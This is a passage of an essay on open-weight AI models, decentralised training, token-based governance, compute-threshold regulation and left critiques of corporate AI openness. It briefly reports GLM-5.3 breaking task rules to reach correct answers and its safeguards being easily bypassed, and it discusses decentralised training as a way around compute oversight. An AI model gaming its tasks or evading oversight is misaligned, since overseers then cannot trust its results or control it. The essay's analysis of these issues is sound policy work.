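| Outside safety research | Often, if the developer gives researchers the access they need |
| Finding faults | Mostly, since testers can find many faults by querying a hosted model |
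| Privacy | Only if the developer lets the customer run a private copy |
| Lower prices | Partly; rival hosts need a licence or the weights |
| Independence from a supplier | No, because the developer could end the access |

Some safety research examines or changes a model's internal workings, and one AISI team's work partly depends on published weights. But researchers can also do a lot with access granted by a developer. In the evaluation of Kimi K3, the British and American institutes compared it with closed US models whose safeguards had been switched off for the tests. However, the developer chooses who gets this access and can turn away critics. Published weights are not always enough for research either. *Deep Ignorance* depended on control over the training data, and Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases gave enough information about its data to meet the Open Source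 Initiative's definition of open-source AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

The idea that many readers will find faults comes from open-source software. The programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and Goertzel and Pitt hoped for the same from open AGI. But nobody can read billions of weights as a programmer reads code, so outsiders mostly find faults by testing what a model does. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular caught GLM-5.3 breaking the rules of its tasks to reach correct answers. Epoch AI's researchers paid for hosted access to GLM-5.3, so their Firefox experiment didn't need a copy of the weights either. Faults are also harder to repair than in a hosted service, because Z.ai can publish a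 better version but can't replace the copies people already have.

The privacy argument for open weights is stronger. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) points out that users have to trust a host's promise of confidentiality, while someone who runs a model on their own machines doesn't send their data to anyone. Few people can afford to run the best open models themselves, though. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a configuration of 64 or more specialised chips for running it. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Most users of the largest open models therefore still have to trust a hosting company, though they can choose among several.

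Prices have fallen, which benefits attackers as well as legitimate users. Mozilla estimates that performance comparable to GPT-4 cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs $0.40 now, and it attributes much of the fall to open models, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and better chips and methods would have lowered prices anyway. AISI compared two models directly on hacking tasks that both solved every time, and found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

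Independence is the benefit that most clearly requires published weights. When Anthropic retired two models, every application built on them had to switch or stop working, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Refusals can also hurt people with legitimate requests. When Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, asked closed models for help during a cyberattack, their safeguards blocked the request, so it defended itself with a GLM model instead, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. A scheme giving trusted defenders fuller access to closed models might have solved the problem, but only for organisations that had already joined it.

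### Reliance on a few Chinese companies

Most of the best open-weight models now come from China. Chinese models' share of the tokens that businesses used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to @IT. The newsletter Technically cites an estimate that about 70% of new models derived from existing ones were based on Alibaba's Qwen.

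On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on companies' growing use of Chinese AI models. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs acknowledge that companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and good, but they call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

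Releasing a model's weights distributes only some of the rights over AI. A company with Qwen on its own servers can use and change it, but a handful of firms still decide what the next models will be like and whether to publish them. Meta, once the leading publisher of open-weight models, has since released a closed one. Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and K3, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest recent model. Governments can also intervene. In October, China proposed export controls on some AI technology for hacking.

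If most derived models descend from Qwen, a flaw or hidden bias in Qwen could affect all of those models, so thousands of independent owners wouldn't provide the variety that Buterin wanted among protectors.

Even so, Chinese open models have made many users less dependent on American companies, and the order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed why that is useful. The chairs' proposal to build American alternatives would spread control further. A ban without good alternatives would concentrate it, and good alternatives don't exist yet, since Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind the best closed models when it came out. When the White House suggested in July that it might restrict Chinese models, 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, signed a letter opposing limits on open models.

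### Should precaution keep open models behind?

An August 2025 essay in AI Frontiers objects to the emerging practice of openly releasing only models that are weaker than the best closed ones. It argues that governments should permit open models by default and restrict them only on reasonably confident evidence of a risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Some of the protection can come from others, such as security companies that repair software and synthetic DNA suppliers that screen their customers. If open models are held back, the essay warns, workers and small businesses will have to rent essential tools from a few companies, which it calls "digital feudalism". It would accept mandatory outside testing before release, with developers documenting why they went ahead.

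The essay's claim that the best models gave malicious people only negligible advantages was reasonable in 2025. Since GLM-5.3, it has been hard to defend for hacking, although nothing so far amounts to a catastrophe. Asking for strong evidence also works badly when a release can't be undone, because the most convincing evidence may come from the harm itself.

Staying a little behind also seems less harmful than the essay suggests. Somebody running Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly what the best closed model offered at the start of September, which is far from serfdom. This holds only while the lag is short. The lag now comes mostly from differences in money and compute, but a law requiring open models to stay behind could lengthen it, especially if the companies that gain from the law help write it.

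Such a rule would also have to cover Chinese developers. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, but Anthropic's researchers still got past them easily, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If the US restrained only its own companies, users who wanted open weights would rely even more on Chinese models.

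The case for delaying a model's release is strongest where defenders can use the time. Software companies can fix many flaws in a few months, so it makes sense to delay publishing a model that is a big advance in hacking while they use a similar model to find those flaws. A few months would achieve much less against engineered diseases, because defences such as cleaner indoor air take far longer. But filtering seems to work better there, and it affects ordinary users little. A developer could therefore filter out dangerous biology, delay models that are big advances in hacking, and publish most others without waiting. It would have to test its models with the safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because some people who download the weights will remove the safeguards.

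## Whether advanced AI can be trained and governed without a centre

People who download a model still depend on a company to train the next one. Decentralised training would weaken that dependence by letting many people pool their chips over the internet. The chips would have to work together over slow connections, and somebody would still have to decide what to train and on what terms.

### Why training usually happens in one place

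In ordinary training, many machines hold copies of the same model, and each uses a different part of a batch of data to calculate how the weights should change. The machines then average their results, make the same change and start the next batch. Without the averaging, their copies would diverge.

An update contains one number for every weight. For a model with 70 billion weights, at 16 bits (two bytes) per number, an update is 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. Sending it takes about 19 minutes over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, and about three seconds over the 400-gigabit links common in data centres, where engineers shorten the delay further by splitting the data among many links and sending it while the chips compute.

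Training repeats this exchange many times. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a figure of about 235,000 updates for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model. At 19 minutes each, communication alone would take more than eight years. DeepSeek-V3 is almost ten times larger than the model in this example, and sending its updates over a typical home connection would take about 5,000 years.

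Ordinary training also makes every machine wait for the slowest. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026). A data centre keeps spare machines for this, but a network of volunteers has to expect members to leave without warning.

### Communicating less often

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication" training. A "worker" in this method can be one machine or a cluster with fast internal links. As Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe it, training goes in rounds:

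1. Each worker receives a copy of the shared model and its own portion of the data.
2. It trains its copy for several hundred steps without contacting anyone.
3. It works out the difference between the weights it started with and the weights it has now.
4. The workers average their differences.
5. An "outer update" applies the average to the shared model.
6. Every worker receives the new shared model and starts again.

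If θ stands for the shared weights and θᵢ for worker *i*'s weights after local training, the average difference among *k* workers is

Δ = (1/*k*) × Σ(θ − θᵢ),

and the simplest outer update changes θ to θ − αΔ, where α sets the size of the step. With α = 1, the new shared model is just the average of the workers' models. DeepMind's version also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds, which worked better.

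If workers share their results every 500 steps, a training run of 235,000 steps needs 470 exchanges. At 19 minutes each, these exchanges take about six days in total, compared with more than eight years if workers shared results after every step.

With eight workers, DeepMind's method produced a model that predicted text slightly better than one trained in the ordinary way on the same amount of data and compute. But the largest model in these experiments had only 400 million weights, and adding workers makes training less efficient. Using measurements from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that going from one worker to eight is like losing a third of the compute. It estimates that 10,000 workers might need six times as much compute as a central run to reach the same performance.

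Compression makes each exchange smaller. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each worker sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This cut each block from 65,536 bits to 896, and the whole update from 140 gigabytes to about 1.9, which took 15 seconds to send. Each worker stored the changes it left out and added them to the next round, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent. Later versions of DiLoCo also send the model one part at a time while training continues, which avoids much of the remaining delay.

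All these methods need every worker to hold the whole model, which rules out most people's machines. Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralised training, splits the model into stages instead. Each graphics card holds one stage, and each piece of text passes through the stages in order. Pluralis compresses the signals between stages about a hundredfold. In the background, machines that hold the same stage average a random 5% of their weights every 20 steps.

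### The record so far

These are four of the main decentralised pre-training runs. An operation is a single calculation. The compute figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B use the standard estimate of six operations per weight per token.

| Model and organiser | Weights | Tokens of data | Operations | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved; up to 14 at once, each with eight data-centre chips |
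| Consilience, Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved |
| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI (Templar) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | Open; at least 70 in all and up to 20 at once, each with eight or more data-centre chips |
| Pluralis-8B, Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10²² | Open; 330 machines in all and about 60 at once, mostly with consumer graphics cards |

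0G Labs (2026), a rival company, says it trained a larger model, with 107 billion weights, in July 2025, using technology it developed with China Mobile. In March 2026 it began to retrain the model publicly and promised to release the weights.

Covenant-72B is the most impressive of the four. During training, its chips spent about 94% of the time computing, communicating for 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of work. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had nearly twice as much training data. INTELLECT-1 scored 33%, and Consilience scored 24%, about what random guessing would give. But Llama 2 came out in 2023, so the best decentralised model of early 2026 was roughly level with a centrally trained model almost three years older.

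Pluralis-8B came closer to the ideal of ordinary people pooling their computers. Over 40 days in May and June 2026, the network did 63% as much training as a central cluster would have done with the same compute, and the model learned almost as well as a centrally trained one. Demand was high, and 404 of the 612 internet addresses that tried to join never got in. Still, many contributors were probably using servers, since the median machine had 504 gigabytes of RAM, far more than a home computer has.

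None of these runs was near the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, and Covenant-72B, which finished later, falls in the same range. Even a centrally run project that relies on donated chips can use more compute. In September 2026 the non-profit Marin project began training a model with 535 billion weights, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Only 23 billion of those weights are active at a time, but training the model on 18 trillion tokens takes about five times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

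### How far the method could scale

Epoch AI thinks the internet's limited bandwidth won't stop decentralised training runs from becoming much larger. The compute used in the largest decentralised runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI thinks the supply of chips will probably limit the growth of decentralised training. It compares decentralised training with two other networks. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. A hundred days at that rate would give about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what it took to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same sum could pay for a frontier AI training run by 2025 standards. Epoch AI expects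 that decentralised training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but it does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

The comparison with Bitcoin seems too optimistic, because Bitcoin's operators buy equipment to earn coins they can sell. Nobody can charge much for a model that anyone may download, so a network that publishes its weights has to pay contributors from donations, token sales or some other business. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a possible solution in which no participant holds the complete weights. People could use the model only through the network, which could charge them and pay its contributors. But the model would then no longer be open, as with Goertzel's plan to protect Hyperon's pooled skill.

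Networks can get further by improving models that already exist. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training rewards the successful attempts, is easier to spread across a network because most of the work is generating the attempts. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to improve QwQ-32B, one of Alibaba's open-weight models. The network still relies on whoever trained the original model, however, and Prime Intellect ran its next, larger project, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster.

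### Scattered machines and central decisions

A big company could train one model across many sites and still make every decision itself, so spreading out the machines doesn't necessarily spread out control of them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes such a training run across a dozen sites, for a developer that can't get enough electricity in one place.

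The organisers of the four networks in the table also kept most decisions to themselves. Each organiser chose the data and the model's design and wrote the training software. Prime Intellect and Nous decided who could take part. Covenant AI let in anyone with the hardware, but a Bittensor validator scored each contribution by how much it reduced the model's errors on a sample of data, and chose which contributions to use in each round. The validator gave a negative score to any participant whose work helped more on random data than on its assigned data, because that participant had probably copied somebody else. These are sensible precautions against cheating, but they also let whoever writes the scoring rules decide what counts as useful work.

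Pluralis kept even more control. A service called the Authorizer checked each machine, assigned it a stage and could later exclude it by refusing to renew its credentials. Only Pluralis's own machines averaged the weights. Avraham and colleagues say that no single party has the full model, because each participant holds only one stage. But Pluralis had machines in all seven stages and alone ran the first and last, so it could have assembled the whole model. Avraham and colleagues concede that "this run was not decentralized" and present a network without central coordination as a goal.

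Marin shows that a model can be developed openly without being trained on scattered machines. The project trains its model on chips donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. It publishes its code, experiments and training logs as it goes, so outsiders can learn more about how the model is made than they could from the finished weights. But the project depends on a donor, much as a decentralised network depends on its contributors.

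### Governing by token

Blockchain projects usually try to share decisions through a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. Holders of a tradable token vote on proposals, and software carries out the result. Each token normally gives one vote, which the holder can delegate to someone else. People buy tokens, earn them by working for the network or receive them from the founders. Votes are allocated by token rather than by person because anyone can open thousands of wallets, and the network can't tell how many belong to the same person.

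In practice, a few holders dominate voting in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) examined 21 DAOs and found that voting rights were highly concentrated. Delegation did little to spread them, because in most of the DAOs, delegates who mainly represented a single holder held most of the votes. *Blockchain Governance* (2024) found the same concentration in four large financial DAOs. According to *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), voters who each have more than 5% of the votes on a proposal together control 76.2% of the voting power.

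Turnout makes this worse. *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024) studied Compound, a lending network, and reports that the largest holders vote more often than others. Voting on a blockchain can also require a fee, which matters more to small holders. In late August 2026, the blockchain Cardano was struggling to fill seats on the committee that checks whether decisions follow its constitution. The vote to fill them needed approval from 67% of elected delegates' voting power and 51% of network operators', but had reached only 51.7% and 10.8%, according to CVJ.CH's *Cardano und Solana* (2026). If it failed, the committee would be too small to act, and the network couldn't change its rules or spend its treasury.

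Votes in a DAO can be bought, because the tokens that carry them are for sale. *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2023) cites examples of people who held tokens only for the duration of one proposal. Exchanges also hold large numbers of tokens for their customers. In August 2026, tokens staked through the exchange Kraken decided the first binding vote on the Solana blockchain, which concerned the supply of its currency, according to Protos' *Kraken tips Solana's razor-thin inflation vote*. The proposal needed two-thirds and got 67%; it would have got about 64% if Kraken's block had voted the other way. If a DAO controlled a powerful AI model, a company or government could buy enough tokens to take control of the model without persuading any of the other members.

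Bittensor hosted the training of Covenant-72B, but its token holders cannot vote on the protocol. They can steer new rewards towards the subnets they favour by staking tokens, but any two of three keyholders can change or pause the network. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* reports that the keyholders are employees of the Opentensor Foundation, which has not disclosed their names. A separate body, the Rao Foundation, runs the machines that add new entries to the blockchain.

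In April 2026, a month after the Covenant-72B paper appeared, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network's governance "decentralization theatre" and said Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves really controlled it. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports Dare's claims that Steeves had cut off rewards to Covenant's subnets, removed its power to moderate its own community channels and sold tokens to pressure it. Steeves did not address the accusations directly. The price of Bittensor's token fell 15% within two hours. Covenant, the network's best-known AI developer, had no independent body to appeal to in the dispute.

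### Can better voting rules fix this?

One remedy is to give large holders less than proportional influence. Under quadratic voting, for example, 100 tokens might give ten votes instead of 100. But somebody who split the 100 tokens among 100 wallets would still get 100 votes, so the network would need proof that each wallet belonged to a different person. Many people join blockchains to avoid that sort of identification.

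Another approach is to make voters lock up their tokens for months or years, which stops anyone from buying influence for a single vote. After Covenant AI left, Steeves proposed something similar for the ownership of subnets. Lock-ups reward commitment, but they favour people who can afford to tie up their money.

A network can also separate votes from income. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) compares the tokens of 48 DAOs to the different classes of shares in a company and examines how the way these tokens grant voting and financial rights concentrates power. An AI network could use tokens that carry no votes to pay people who supply computing power. It could give votes to its users or to people the model affects, but it would then have to decide who qualified.

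Bittensor's planned reform would let large stakeholders and subnet owners block proposals. But TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input* reports that only approved accounts, mostly controlled by the Opentensor Foundation, could make proposals. The reform would add no check until the new seats are filled. Steeves has set a target of about December 2027 for full decentralisation.

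These reforms could make token governance fairer, but they don't give the general public a say. A DAO represents its members, and an AI model can affect millions of people who never joined.

### Rules that depend on finding data centres

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The European Union requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California requires transparency and incident reports from developers who use more than 10²⁶. Regulators can check compliance partly because frontier data centres are too big to hide. They show up in satellite images and use a lot of electricity.

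Some supporters of decentralised training want to remove this advantage. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) notes that governments can regulate compute because it is easy to detect and a few suppliers control it, and says that a decentralised protocol "attacks this bottleneck directly". The aim is to let smaller groups train capable models, but the same technique would also help a developer evade safety rules.

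So far the effect is small. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the European compute threshold and about a two-hundredth of California's. If decentralised runs keep growing twentyfold a year, as they have in the past, one could cross the European threshold in 2027. Rahman (2026) used a simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* to argue that a well-funded developer could secretly exceed such thresholds with scattered hardware, though less efficiently than in a data centre. The largest simulated runs go far beyond anything people have tried, and Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI. He recommends that governments track chips, protect whistleblowers, examine companies' accounts, and require owners to register clusters based on memory as well as computing power.

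A secret developer has to buy thousands of chips without anybody noticing or talking. A public network instead has to advertise to attract strangers, and Pluralis even ran a live dashboard. Regulators can easily find such a network, but they might not be able to stop it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the "no off-switch problem" and warns that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier runs within a decade if decentralised training keeps growing.

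Existing networks still have central points where they can be stopped. Pluralis could have shut its run down, and Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through storage run by a single company, Cloudflare. Buterin's proposed lock on industrial AI chips would also have stopped Covenant-72B, but not most of the consumer graphics cards that contributed to Pluralis-8B. If designers remove these central points, a government that discovered a dangerous run would have to persuade enough participants to stop before training finished.

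## Left critiques of corporate AI and of openness

Left critics of AI tend to start by asking who contributed to a model and who profits from it. These questions would still apply to a model trained on thousands of scattered computers, because it would still learn from text that other people wrote, and somebody would still have to label examples and rate its answers. Left critics agree with decentralists that a few companies have too much power. But most of them blame private ownership of AI and of the resources behind it, which doesn't end when a company publishes a model's weights.

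### Knowledge, labour and monopoly

The complaint with the longest history is that AI companies turn common knowledge into private property. In notebooks from 1857–58, Karl Marx predicted that industry would depend less on each worker's effort and more on society's general knowledge, built into machines that capitalists owned. Matteo Pasquinelli applied this idea to AI in *The Eye of the Master* (2023), arguing that AI imitates how people organise work together rather than how the brain works. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires, which took other people's resources and justified this as progress.

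One left critique is that a language model would be worth little without the writing it learned from, that most of the writers never agreed to this use and get nothing for it, and that the companies therefore owe something to the writers or the public. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, accepts the first premise in Meta's August 2026 letter *The Future is for Everyone*, writing that all AI models "are derived from human knowledge". But he concludes that developers should be free to learn from anything they can observe.

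In June 2025 a US judge mostly sided with the companies, ruling that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. But Anthropic had also kept a library of pirated books, and it later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims.

It is less clear whom the companies should pay for everything else. If they divided $10 billion a year among a billion people whose writing they had used, each person would get $10. The argument therefore works better as a case for common ownership than for individual royalties. Stricter copyright could entrench the largest companies, because they can afford licences that a volunteer project can't.

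Critics also object to how companies treat the people who prepare their data. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that workers in Kenya had taken home between $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling text for OpenAI, some of it describing sexual abuse. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after Google forced her out, studies the industry's reliance on such workers, many of them in poorer countries. She told TIME that many people want to imagine "that there are no humans involved", and that this is part of an effort to hide what is going on. *Feeding the Machine* (2024), by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, follows workers along the AI supply chain, including a data annotator in Uganda and a technician at an Icelandic data centre.

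Employers can argue that these jobs may pay more than the local alternatives, but the workers would still have little bargaining power, since a client can move the contract to another country. Publishing the model doesn't help them either, because they earn no more than before, even though everybody who downloads it benefits from their work.

A third complaint is that AI extends existing monopolies. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that AI's advances in the previous decade owed less to new science than to the data and computing power that a few internet companies had already gathered. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a report from the institute, finds that challengers have hardly changed this. According to the report, the main companies were still Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic,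 and larger technology companies backed the last two.

OpenAI and Anthropic complicate this complaint. Both are fairly new and have overtaken several of the older giants at building models, which suggests that newcomers can win a large share of the market. But both relied on money and chips from companies like Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so those companies could profit whichever newcomer won.

### What companies gain from talk of AGI

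Left critics also accuse AI companies of using hopes and fears about the future to escape responsibility now. The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because people who expect it to solve everything can justify almost any harm. For example, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt dismissed the climate harm from data centres, arguing that people are bad at coordinating on climate change and AI has a better chance of solving it. The institute responds that solving climate change mostly requires political will and international cooperation, which more capable AI wouldn't provide.

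The report says promises of AGI also benefit the companies by keeping investors paying for data centres and by making AI developers look like experts on medicine or education, so nurses and parents have less say over how hospitals and schools use AI. The institute thinks warnings of extinction have much the same effect as promises of utopia, since both make AI seem all-powerful and encourage the US to race China.

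This explains why companies like to talk about AGI, but a claim can be useful to a company and still be true. The institute supported its doubts with a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. It also argued that models can only reflect, compress and remix what people have already made. Models have since produced new results in research mathematics, which makes that claim hard to maintain. Some warnings also don't help the industry, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that nobody should build superintelligence.

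The complaint about accountability doesn't depend on any forecast. Even if AGI is two years away, a company should answer for what its current products do to workers and users.

### Why "open" AI can stay closed

David Gray Widder, Whittaker and Sarah Myers West turned this suspicion of the industry's language on the word "open" in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). They accept that publishing a model can let outsiders inspect it, reuse it and build on it. But they argue that this doesn't, by itself, give people democratic control of AI or create much competition, because a few companies still dominate most of what goes into making a model:

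- Companies often publish weights without the training data.
- Labelling data and rating answers takes a great deal of labour, which companies pay for and seldom document.
- Most developers build models with software frameworks that large companies created, notably Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow.
- The best chips for training large models and serving them to many users mostly come from Nvidia and work with its proprietary software.

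The argument contains two objections. The first is that some companies call a model open but withhold its data, which they could fix by publishing more. The second is that other people lack the data centres, which publishing more would not provide. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) likewise concludes that openness alone doesn't distribute power, although it reports that open models cost about a sixth as much to deploy as closed ones. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) adds that whoever makes an open model still chooses the values built into it through its data, training and terms of use.

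*Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models on their own machines. Members openly discussed missing data and restrictive licences, so they don't seem to be misled when companies call such models "open source", though regulators or the public may be. They recognised that few of them could use a full training recipe anyway, and mainly wanted useful models that they controlled.

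Widder and his co-authors also ask why a company would give away something so expensive. One reason is that outsiders who build with the company's tools give it free help, since their work will, "like Lego, snap into place" with its own systems (quoted in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, 2025). Free models also hurt rivals that sell access to theirs, and a company that makes its money from advertising benefits from cheap, good models much as a carmaker benefits from cheap petrol. Openness can bring lighter regulation too. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but the exemption doesn't cover frontier models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

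### Meta's changes of policy

Zuckerberg has been frank about some of these motives. In a 2024 essay, he said Meta must avoid "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem", according to TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*. Entrepreneur reported that he also said releasing models "doesn't undercut" Meta's revenue, because selling AI isn't its business. Meta's licences protected it from its largest rivals. The *Llama 3.2 Community License*, for instance, required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission.

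Meta's policy changed along with its ambitions. Fortune (2025) reported that by July 2025 Zuckerberg was talking about superintelligence and had become more cautious about publishing models. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, its first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. *Life After Llama* reports that this worried developers who had built projects on the earlier Llama models.

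Four months later, Zuckerberg announced in his letter that Meta would publish some models again. He presents much of the decentralist case as Meta's own position. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. He wants many AI systems, each loyal to a different person, to keep one another in check. On the same day, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a single graphics card.

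In October Meta unveiled two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Wonder Full, but did not release their weights. Three days later it released Muse Spark Open, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). This was the best American open-weight model at the time, but Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, placed it behind the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. He also criticised its licence. Companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement to deploy the model in products, and products that use it must display "Built with Muse". The terms also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train other models on them.

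Meta's record fits Widder and his co-authors' account quite well. The company published its models while it trailed OpenAI and wasn't selling AI, and began to keep the best ones to itself once it had caught up. Safety concerns could also explain some of this, and outsiders can't easily tell the motives apart. Whatever its motives, Meta made each decision alone. Zuckerberg has promised that independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases, but he controls the company, and the directors answer to its shareholders.

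A self-interested release can still do good, since people who downloaded Llama kept their copies when Meta changed course. The letter's larger weakness is that most people would receive their "personal superintelligence" as a service on Meta's computers. Zuckerberg promises a private mode that even Meta can't see into, but the company's current policies let it train on nearly every interaction with its AI, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the letter and no mention of advertising, which pays for Meta's AI. Zuckerberg also says people will stay in control only if Meta, other leading laboratories and cloud companies build enough compute and devote most of it to people's goals, so his balance of power would depend on the restraint of the companies it is supposed to check.

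### TESCREAL and its critics

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have gone further and attacked the ideas behind AGI itself. They call these ideas TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that superhuman AI will arrive fairly soon), cosmism (the hope that humanity's descendants will spread through space), rationalism (the movement Yudkowsky started to improve reasoning), effective altruism (using evidence to do as much good as possible) and longtermism (giving great weight to the far future).

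*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's argument. In the early twentieth century, eugenicists tried to improve the human "stock" by controlling who had children. Some of them developed transhumanism, and the other TESCREAL movements grew from it or have close ties to it. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements still share many members, a fixation on intelligence, and a belief that the future holds either paradise or extinction. The movements' rich supporters have given tens of billions of dollars, much of it towards building AGI.

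DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* then argues that pursuing AGI does harm whether or not anyone achieves it. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it is for, but nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do everything. Such systems also use enormous amounts of energy and data, and the damage falls mostly on marginalised people. The paper says that companies then talk about "safety" to avoid answering for this. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with a clear, limited purpose.

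This objection to untestable systems doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. It is also a serious problem for open release, because a developer who publishes a general-purpose model has even less idea what people will use it for. But the objection is somewhat overstated, because evaluators can test for particular dangers such as hacking, as the AI Security Institute does, even if they can't test every possible use.

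The historical argument is more open to dispute. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading eugenicist, but an idea's origins don't show that it is wrong. Gebru and Torres also quote offensive remarks by present-day figures, which are better evidence, but only about the people who made or defended them.

Critics of the TESCREAL label object most to how it lumps people together. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share premises that outsiders may miss, such as that human minds aren't unique and that AI will shape the whole future. Brennan compares this to Republicans and Democrats both believing in elections. But someone can accept one of the seven ideas and reject the rest, and Brennan complains that Torres often treats them as a single ideology. *Against TESCREALISM* adds that Democratic politics is also influential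 in AI, so influence is a poor reason to include something in the bundle. Torres agreed in a Mindplex interview that transhumanists in the late 2000s seldom talked about sacrificing present people for future ones.

The grouping does not help much with the question of who should control AI. It puts Andreessen with Buterin, and it puts Goertzel, who wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), with Yudkowsky, although the members of each pair disagree on that question.

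Brennan then argues that the dispute is really about which future to want, since Torres has called for an end to economic growth and perhaps to technological innovation. Brennan points out that before modern medicine and industry, about half of all children died before age 15. This is a strong reply to Torres's more sweeping statements, but it doesn't answer the rest of the paper, because one can object to untestable systems and exploited workers without wanting growth to stop.

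### Transhumanism from the left

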